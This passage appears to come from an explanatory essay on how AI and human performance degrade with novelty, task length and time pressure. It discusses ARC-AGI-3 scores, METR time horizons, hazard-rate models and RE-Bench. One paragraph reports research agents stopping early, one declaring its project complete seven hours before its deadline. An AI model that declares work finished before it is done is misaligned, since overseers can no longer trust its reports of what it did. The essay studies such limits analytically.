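GPT-4 initially scored almost 10 points higher than people but fell 29 points behind once the blank moved, while replacing every digit with a symbol barely lowered its score. It correctly located the blank in all nine positions, so it had not misread the grid. A tester might well have guessed that the symbols were the bigger change. Novelty is hard to grade by eye because the alterations have no natural order, and one that looks small can cause most of the drop.

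In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) offered another explanation for the letter-string results. To use a shuffled alphabet, a solver must find each letter's position in the list, and language models of the time were bad at counting. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 a tool for writing and running short programs, and it used the tool to look up letter positions without being told to. On a fully shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 did worse than people when it lacked the tool, but about as well as they did when it had the tool. They concluded that the weakness was in counting, not analogy.

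In their experiment, some of the improvement could come from reasoning rather than the tool, because they told the plain version of GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with the tool usually reasoned at length first. The version with the tool also answered only 120 problems, so its score has a margin of error of up to about ±9 points. Lewis and Mitchell had already checked that GPT-4 could name the next letter in their altered alphabets at least 99% of the time. This makes it less likely that counting alone caused its failures, although solving an analogy takes several such steps in a row.

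It matters a great deal to a psychologist whether GPT-4 failed at counting or at analogy. It matters less to an employer who needs the answers, because they are wrong either way. But the reply is useful to both because it shows that GPT-4's steep decline depended on how the model was working. Its performance fell much less steeply when it had a tool and room to reason.

Changing only the answer options can lower a model's score. Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice medical exam questions and replaced the right answer with "none of the other answers". On 68 such questions, six models lost between about 9 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 38 points (Llama 3.3). A model that had learned to recognise the usual answer would no longer find it among the options. The altered questions may also be harder even for a solver who hasn't seen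 the originals, who has to rule out every other option instead of spotting a good one. Without doctors' scores on both versions, we can't tell how much of the loss is due to novelty.

The GPT models in the analogy studies are several generations old, so their curves are evidence about the method but not about the models on sale in late 2026.

### ARC-AGI-3 and how quickly a gap can close

The newest models have faced tests designed from the start to be unfamiliar. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds reasoning tests, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and must work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the test, describes a check for novelty in which the designers asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least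 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

At launch, people could solve every game, while the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. These figures measure different things, because ten members of the public tried each game and it qualified if at least two of them finished it. The 100% figure for people therefore doesn't mean that a typical person could solve every game. The designers also sent back for revision any game that too few people finished. As with Ullman's cropped photographs, the choice of material favoured one side.

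The AI score measures efficiency. On each level, it divides the number of moves that a fairly good human player needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result:

level score = (human moves / model moves)²

The ratio is capped at 1.15, and a level the model fails to finish earns zero. Because the ratio is squared, a model that takes twice as many moves as the human player scores 25% on that level. Squaring makes near-misses look bad, but it cannot explain scores below 1%. Even though later levels count for more, finishing only the easy first level of a five-level game at human speed would earn 6.7%, so the models at launch were making almost no progress.

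AI models improved very fast on ARC-AGI-3. The record before Claude Opus 5 was 7.8%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records that model's score as 30.2% on 24 July. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November.

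| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, whereas the adapted setup preserves its reasoning from move to move and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the standard setup. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair.

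Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A researcher comparing models wants the same conditions for all of them, while a company that will run the model with its memory switched on wants the score from that setup. The choice can change which model ranks first. ARC Prize's results table lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably with an adapted setup, behind GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. On the standard setup, Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead.

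General help with memory is different from a setup built around particular games. In one experiment, a hand-built setup raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Because high scores on familiar material may not carry over even to slightly different material, the foundation keeps 110 of its 135 games private and deliberately makes them unlike the public ones.

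By September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, less than six months after the launch scores had seemed to show a basic human advantage. An earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, became outdated almost as quickly. It asks the solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a best score of 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the test in November 2026.

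Current models' scores on the three versions of the test form a rough curve. ARC-AGI-1 uses simpler grid puzzles than ARC-AGI-2, and ARC-AGI-3 adds exploration and hidden goals. The scores below combine ARC Prize's table with Faisal's standard-setup figures for the top two models.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% |
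| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Inkling 2 Small is two points behind the leaders on ARC-AGI-1 but at least 67 points behind on ARC-AGI-3. A buyer who saw only the first column would have no warning of the larger gap. Between the second and third columns, the top two models swap places and Inkling 2 Small falls from third to last. However, the bottom three all score below 6% on ARC-AGI-3, so their order there means little. The tests differ in difficulty, format and scoring as well as novelty, so we can't attribute the steepness of the fall to unfamiliarity alone.

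The tests also don't stay unfamiliar. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier version, the model's reasoning used ARC's own code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material. It warns that a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them and train on the successful solutions, so that a supposedly new puzzle resembles ones the model has already seen. A rising score on a fixed test can therefore mean that the model copes better with novelty or that the test contains less of it, and the score alone doesn't show which. ARC Prize attributed the jump by Opus 5 to stronger logical reasoning, which may well be right.

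## How does success fall as tasks get longer?

Task length is easier to measure than novelty because it has an obvious unit, the time a skilled person needs to finish the task. METR, a non-profit research group, uses this unit to test how well AI agents perform as tasks get longer. It is best known for a chart of how fast AI is improving. Every point on that chart comes from a degradation curve, which plots an agent's success rate against task length.

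### METR's time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals were timed on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or a researcher's estimate where there was no usable time. Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times.

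For each agent, the team fitted a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time:

logit p = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time in minutes, so the stress level rises by one whenever the task length doubles. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, so it is a threshold in the sense used so far. The 80% horizon is defined the same way, using 80%.

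The ratio of the two horizons measures the steepness of the curve. If every doubling of length halves the odds of success (β ≈ 0.69), it takes two doublings to get from 4 to 1 (80%) to even odds (50%), so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. In general,

80% horizon / 50% horizon = 2^(−1.39/β)

A ratio near 1 means that success collapses within a narrow range of lengths, and a small ratio means a long, gentle decline.

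Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, later wrote for METR (2026) that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, though many people misread it as the time an AI can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Kwa and colleagues also found that, among tasks of the same length, models did worse on "messier" ones, such as those where resources were limited or the environment kept changing.

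The 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Over the next nine months it grew about sixfold, a doubling every three and a half months. In a March research note by Alexander Barry, METR (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first, with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was a little over an hour. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that the tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

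In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR has now added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI tests, its staff considered none of the results useful.

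Zhao (2026) refitted the curves from METR's public data in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The 80% horizons and slopes below come from those fits.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | β per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.1 hours | 41 minutes | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.6 hours | 55 minutes | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 hours | 42 minutes | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 52 minutes | 0.18 | 0.55 |
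| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.8 hours | 63 minutes | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1 hours | 68 minutes | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.2 hours | 129 minutes | 0.13 | 0.46 |

The models with the longest horizons seem to have the gentlest slopes. The curves for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro cross at a task length of about two and a half hours, where both models succeed 59% of the time. GPT-5 has the longer 50% horizon but the shorter 80% horizon, so someone who needs 80% reliability would choose Gemini 3 Pro.

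### Are the slopes really different?

There are good reasons to distrust that crossover. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Zhao's refit has almost the same 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% one. The model was the same, but between the two estimates METR (2026) had moved to a larger set of tasks and then corrected a fitting error that made every curve too shallow.

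METR's formula also has no lapse rate, so occasional failures on trivial tasks flatten the whole curve, as a single blink did for Wichmann and Hill's imaginary observer. Barry tested the effect by counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The newest models' slopes may therefore be gentle partly because of a few failures on easy tasks.

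The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. Errors of this kind generally make a slope look too shallow, because they put some easy tasks among the long ones and some hard tasks among the short ones. The times also depend on who is being timed. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own software. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

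A few tasks can also change a model's measured horizon a lot. When Barry left out the 15% of tasks that METR has made public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model had scored high. Barry found no sign of cheating.

With so much noise, each AI may not need its own slope. Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. Of about a dozen methods, the most accurate gave every AI the same slope and let only the horizon vary. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed this on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, where the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

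If all AIs share a slope, their curves are parallel on a logit scale and never cross. The model with the longest 50% horizon, which a leaderboard would rank first, is then the best choice at every task length and required success rate. The crossover between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro would be an artifact of the fit.

But a shared slope can predict best even if the true slopes differ somewhat. After watching a player bat ten times, a baseball scout will usually predict better by guessing near the league average than by trusting those ten results, even though some players are better than others. METR's roughly 230 tasks are too few to distinguish small differences in slope from noise, but the results suggest that any differences between AIs are too small or too uncertain to help a buyer.

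Nguyen and Fithian also tested whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible rising curve, the same one for all 26 AIs, and estimated its shape from the data. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

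The flat stretch mostly affected the estimates for AIs of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the old and new fits are nearly the same. A tester who compared two-minute tasks with half-hour tasks would still see little decline, and might attribute this to the agent's robustness when it was due to the choice of tasks.

### A constant chance of failing

METR chose the logistic curve because it is standard in psychological testing. It doesn't explain why longer tasks fail more often. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation. A long task is a chain of steps, any of which can ruin the whole. If the *hazard*, the rate of failing at the next moment given no failure so far, stays at a constant λ per minute of human time, the chance of completing a task of length t is

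p = e^(−λt)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Setting p to 0.5 and 0.8 gives a 50% horizon of 0.693/λ and an 80% horizon of 0.223/λ, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon whatever the value of λ. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of completing all three. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

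Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a one-in-four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by carrying on.

At the time, the model fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve and needed one number per agent instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's published results, the 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) later found moderate support for the same formula on 50 problems that combine mathematics and programming. The strongest systems in its April 2026 data had 50% horizons of about 2.5 to 4.3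 hours, measured against the five fastest human solvers.

For the models METR tested, however, the ratio was consistently smaller than a constant hazard predicts. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, and no ratio in the table above is greater than 0.25. The agents failed more short tasks and completed more very long ones than they would have under a constant hazard.

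### A hazard that seems to decline

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

p = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s sets how long the agent typically lasts, and the shape κ sets how the hazard changes over time. When κ = 1, the hazard is constant, which gives Ord's curve. The hazard rises if κ is above 1, as for a part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1, so that an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. The shape also determines the ratio of the horizons.

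| Shape κ | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 32% |
| 0.9 | 28% |
| 0.6 | 15% |
| 0.37 | 5% |

Every AI had a shape parameter below 1, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, while people had one of about 0.37. Hamilton interprets this to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while AI agents keep making errors throughout. Bigger and newer models had lower hazards overall, but their shape parameters were no closer to the human value.

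Ord changed position within two weeks, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. Ord was persuaded because the two-parameter curve's shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The curve's better fit alone proved little, since a two-parameter curve always fits at least as well as its one-parameter special case.

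Ord also pointed out that a low κ isn't good or bad in itself. If a person and an AI had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on tasks longer than that horizon and worse on shorter ones.

The data can't show whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is right. Each fitted better for seven of the 14 language models in Hamilton's analysis. The curves are almost identical in the middle of the range, but according to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. A company that needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 therefore can't read the safe task length off either curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

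### Why the curve cannot show a declining hazard

Zhao objects that Hamilton and Ord inferred what happens during a task from a curve that compares different tasks. Ord had raised the same possibility in a 2025 footnote. To see how the curve can differ from what happens during a task, suppose that half of an agent's tasks at every length are fragile and half are sturdy. Its half-life is 30 minutes on the fragile tasks and 8 hours on the sturdy ones, and both hazards are constant.

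| Task length | Fragile tasks | Sturdy tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the sturdy half, but a benchmark would report only the last column. With a single constant hazard, an agent that succeeds 73% of the time at 30 minutes should succeed less than 1% of the time at 8 hours. This agent succeeds 25% of the time, so an analyst who saw only that column would wrongly conclude that its hazard falls as it works.

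Zhao turns this into a general result:

1. Each of METR's tasks has one length, so nobody observes the same task at two lengths. The horizon curve therefore mixes the change in hazard during a task with the differences between tasks.
2. Take any logistic horizon curve on which a doubling of length at most halves the odds, which is the same as an 80% horizon no longer than a quarter of the 50% one. Tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly that curve, provided the hazards differ from task to task in the right way.
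3. Tasks with rising hazards can produce it too. Suppose each task follows a Weibull curve with its own scale but a common shape k. If the curve for all tasks together has shape κ, then k can be equal to κ or any larger number.

So Hamilton's figure of 0.6 implies only that k is at least 0.6. It could be 0.6 (a falling hazard), 1 (constant) or 2 (rising), and more tasks of the same kind would not help us tell which. When Zhao simulated an agent with constant hazards and varied tasks, the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's figure for any leading model.

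The same doubt applies to the human figure of 0.37. The human curve pools people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty, which would make it shallower than any one person's curve.

### What repeated runs add

METR's agents attempt each task several times, and Zhao uses the repeats to separate the two effects. Suppose the invented agent runs every one-hour task twice. Both runs succeed on 6% of the fragile tasks and 84% of the sturdy ones, for an average of 45%. This is also the agent's success rate for a single run of a two-hour task. The two rates match because, with a constant hazard, succeeding twice at one length is exactly as likely as succeeding once at double the length.

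For other hazards, the equivalent length changes. The chance of succeeding twice at length t equals the chance of succeeding once at length

2^(1/k) × t

The multiplier is 1.4 if hazards rise during a task with k = 2, and 4 if they fall with k = 0.5. An analyst can therefore plot one curve for single runs and another for pairs, then measure the factor separating them along the time axis. A factor of less than 2 points to rising hazards.

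METR's runs of the same task often have the same outcome. On tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if every task of a given length were equally hard, about 60% of the sets of runs would be unanimous, but 83% were. Most of the gradual decline in the horizon curve thus comes from an increase in the share of tasks that an agent can't do as tasks get longer. The curve for a single task, if anyone could measure it, would probably be much steeper.

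Zhao's estimates agree. A constant hazard would give a multiplier of 2. In METR's older data, GPT-5's multiplier was 1.23, with a 95% interval from 1.09 to 1.45, and the intervals for the other four leading models were also entirely below 2. The newer data are less clear. Only five leading models had enough suitable runs for the strictest comparison, and three of them had intervals entirely below 2. When Zhao used only the tasks that people had timed, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely below 2. A declining hazard would give a multiplier above 2, but no interval in either set of data was entirely above 2.

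The result depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm:

- *Runs of the same task are independent.* If a server fault ruins several runs at once, they agree for reasons unrelated to the task, and the hazard seems to rise. The strictest comparison reduces this risk by pairing only runs from different batches.
- *The mix of fragile and sturdy tasks is the same at every length.* Test designers may well choose different kinds of work for their long tasks.
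- *The logistic curve has the right shape.* When Zhao dropped this assumption, the intervals became too wide to be useful.
- *A four-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer.* If it isn't, a high k may only mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time does.

METR's data provide no good evidence that hazards fall during a task and some evidence that they rise. Testers would have to run the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

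*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) comes close to such a test, though with old models. In one task, an agent follows a hidden chain of links, which can be made any length. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with 2 or 4 links, but succeeded 87% of the time with 8 and 13% with 16. A constant hazard would give 0.87², or 76%, with 16 links, so the hazard appears to rise.

Mittal's other evidence is weaker. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But the agents rarely recovered from an error, so the later steps include runs that had already gone wrong, which a hazard would exclude. Mittal also projects 42% success over eight steps by putting an average reliability of 0.61 per step into the constant-hazard formula, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Averaging separate projections for each model and task could give a figure like 42%, because a few near-perfect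 combinations would raise the average, as the sturdy tasks do in the invented example.

### Ten open models on 396 tasks

METR's shared slope implies that models should rank the same on long tasks as on short ones, but *Beyond pass@1* claims they don't. In that study, Khanal and colleagues ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. A 19-task pilot had an uneven mix of subjects, but the main study has 33 tasks for each combination of subject and length group.

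The paper fits a straight line to a model's scores across length groups and defines the slope as the line's change from one group to the next. The slopes printed beside the success rates don't match this definition. GLM-4.5 Air, for example, has a printed slope of −0.002, but fitting a line to its success rates gives −0.096, or a drop of 9.6 points per group. The last two columns below are recalculated from the success rates.

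| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min | Points lost per group | Logits lost per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% | 9.6 | 0.76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 78.8% | 79.8% | 6.0 | 0.59 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% | 4.7 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% | 15.0 | 0.65 |
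| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 52.5% | 62.6% | 55.6% | 4.4 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 8.1% | 5.9 | 0.56 |

GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place on the shortest tasks to fourth on the longest. Khanal and colleagues present this as evidence that capability and reliability rankings diverge. But the top four models were within two points on the shortest tasks, with margins of error of 4 to 5 points, so GLM's first place meant very little. Another table in the same paper lists GLM last of the four on short tasks, at 91%. On the longest tasks it was 13 to 16 points behind the other three, and that gap is probably real. The short tasks failed to separate GLM from the other three, rather than ranking it wrongly, because all four scored near the maximum.

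Most of GLM's weakness was in web research. On tasks of more than half an hour, it solved only 50% of the web research problems, against about 80% for each of its three rivals. It solved 77% of the software problems, slightly more than DeepSeek V3, and 91% of the document problems. A company that wanted an agent for long programming jobs would have no reason to avoid GLM. A single slope across all three subjects hides this difference, just as a single score would.

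Task length also mattered more in some subjects than in others. On a scale that gives credit for partly finished work, the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Human completion time is a poor measure of how demanding document work is for an agent, because a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

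Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts. For Qwen3 30B, they raise the short-task success rate to the fourth power, which predicts 33% success on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, and the observed rate was 22%. This assumes that those tasks are four times as long as the short ones. That may be roughly true of the agent's actions, but the short tasks take humans no more than 5 minutes, so the longer ones take at least six times as long in human time. A factor of 6 predicts 19%, and a factor of 24 predicts 0.1%. Measured in human time, success fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, as it did in METR's data.

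Giving the agents a notepad for recording what they learned did not flatten the decline. On tasks longer than half an hour, it helped none of the ten models and clearly hurt some, perhaps because keeping notes used up steps and space. On ARC-AGI-3, preserving the model's reasoning from move to move greatly raised scores, so the effect of memory seems to depend on how the memory works.

The results for the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, show how little a slope means without the height of the curve. In the main study, Llama lost about as many points per group as Kimi K2.5, though it solved only a quarter of even the shortest tasks. In the pilot, its partial-credit scores were 0.34, 0.15, 0.21 and 0.20 from the shortest group to the longest, a loss of less than 0.04 per group. That slope was gentler than those of six of the other eight models, all of which scored higher than Llama at every length.

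## Who loses more when time is short?

A short deadline leaves the task as it is and cuts the time for doing it, so here the stress level rises as the allowed time shrinks. People usually lose accuracy when they hurry, which psychologists call the *speed–accuracy trade-off*. A person's accuracy starts at chance, because nobody can recognise a picture instantly. It then climbs with time and levels off at a plateau, where extra time no longer helps. One way to write such a curve is

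accuracy(t) = g + (A − g)(1 − exp(−(t/s)^κ))

where g is the guess rate, A is the plateau, s sets how much time the task needs and κ sets how suddenly accuracy rises. (This is the Weibull curve for AI agents turned upside down.) By time s, accuracy has covered 63% of the distance from guessing to the plateau.

How much hurrying lowers performance depends on where the deadline falls. Halving the deadline barely lowers performance if both deadlines are long enough that performance has leveled off (a ceiling effect), or if both are so short that everyone is guessing (a floor effect).

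### Answering at the beep

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2022), in *SATBench*, measured this curve for 148 people recruited online. Each person saw a photograph and had to click one of 16 categories when a beep sounded. The beep came at one of five times, between 500 and 1,500 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and each time had its own block of trials. Fixing the response time matters because people who can answer whenever they like take longer over harder pictures, so their slow answers may be no more accurate than their fast ones.

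Accuracy rose gradually from near chance (6.25%) at the earliest beep to as much as 75% at later ones. Noise and blur lowered the accuracy people could reach but barely changed how steep their curves were, which the researchers measured by how sharply each fitted curve bends. They conclude that the rate at which people fail as time runs out doesn't depend on how hard the picture is.

A standard image network does the same computation for every picture, so it has no curve of this kind. The researchers used four networks that can answer at several stages of their computation, and matched five stages to the five beeps. MSDNet's accuracy hardly changed from its first stage to its last, and SCAN's improved slowly over a narrow range. CNet, which passes partial results forward before its layers have finished, came closest to the human curve. When the pictures got noisier, the steepness of every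 network's curve changed more than that of the human curve.

That last result is fairly solid, because each network used the same stages at every noise level. Whether people or networks lose more per second is harder to say, because stages don't measure time in milliseconds. A modern computer could probably run all five stages before the first beep, while a person's half-second also has to cover moving a mouse. With a real half-second deadline, people would be guessing and the networks would probably lose nothing. The researchers also discarded data from 45 other participants who mostly missed the beep, so the human curve describes people who are good at keeping time.

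### How long a person needs to look

A deadline limits how long people can think, whereas many vision experiments limit how long people can look at a picture and then give them unlimited time to answer. The shortest display time at which people recognise a picture, its *minimum viewing time*, can measure the picture's difficulty, much as METR grades tasks by how long they take a person.

The time people need to recognise an object varies widely. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) used minimal images, tiny crops like those Ullman and colleagues had studied. People needed to see these for much longer, up to seconds, to recognise them as well as they recognised whole objects shown for 50 milliseconds. The crops were small enough to see without moving the eyes, so the paper attributes the delay to working out the parts inside the object. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing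 objects in unusual poses* (2024), 24 people saw oddly positioned objects for 40 or 150 milliseconds, then saw them again with no time limit. They found the second round very easy but still took two seconds per picture on average.

The time limit complicates the comparisons on noisy pictures. Geirhos and colleagues gave people a fifth of a second to see each picture, which is plenty for a clear photograph of an elephant but perhaps not for a badly blurred one. People's curves might therefore have been flatter if they had been able to look for longer.

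### What counts as time for an AI system?

Testers can limit an AI system's running time, its number of attempts, or its number of *tokens*, the word fragments a language model writes as it reasons. None of these limits converts to human minutes at a fixed rate.

Agents spend some of their clock time waiting. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks that are suitably difficult for another model. An agent running Kimi K3 scored 0.184 on 24 assignments with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes. The extra time mostly helped it get the difficulty right, which it could do only by running the other model on a draft and adjusting. An agent that thought faster would still have had to wait for those runs.

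Agents also stop early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents worked on research projects for days, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. The paper suggests that agents have learned from human writing what a few hours' work looks like, and don't account for being able to reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in that time. So an agent's score at a long time limit may reflect a much shorter period of work.

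A tester can't always find the score for a short deadline by looking partway through a long run. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gave a machine-learning agent several time limits, with otherwise almost identical instructions. The agent's performance after the same number of hours varied significantly with its time limit, which suggests that it paced itself. Similarly, a student with three hours for an essay might spend the first on reading, and would have little to hand in if the exam ended then.

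### RE-Bench, where people overtook the agents

The best-known crossover between people and AI agents involves time. In 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. They include speeding up a kernel (a small program for a graphics processor), running an experiment on how performance changes with model size, and training the language model GPT-2 to answer questions. More than 60 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The agents ran on models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

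Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) summarises the results:

| Time budget | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as people |
| 8 hours | People scored slightly higher than the agents |
| 32 hours | People scored twice as high as the agents |

The crossover therefore came between two and eight hours, probably near the upper end. People lost proportionally more when time was short. They scored double what the agents did at 32 hours but only a quarter as much at two hours, an eightfold drop relative to the agents. If the agents' score halved over that range, people's score must have fallen to about a sixteenth of its 32-hour level.

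The budget is the time limit for one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts. Each person had eight hours, so 32 hours of human work means four separate attempts, presumably by different experts, of which only the best counts. Four experts are likely to try more varied approaches than four runs of one agent, and that variety could explain part of the human lead at 32 hours.

The human score at two hours may also be misleading. Kwa and colleagues explain that the experts had an eight-hour limit and were told to get the best score they could. The two-hour scores presumably come from partway through those attempts, when many experts would still have been reading the code. Experts with only two hours would probably have aimed for a quick improvement and scored higher. The experts could also use AI tools, so the benchmark compared AI working alone with people who had AI help.

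The exact ratios also depend on the scoring. In one RE-Bench problem, the solver has to speed up a program that initially takes 300 seconds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model cut this to 47 seconds, compared with 94 for the human reference solution, and counts this as double the human score. But the model saved 253 seconds and the human solution saved 206, so by time saved the model was only 23% better. The "four times as high" ratio could shrink in the same way, although the agents would still be ahead.

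### Later models on RE-Bench

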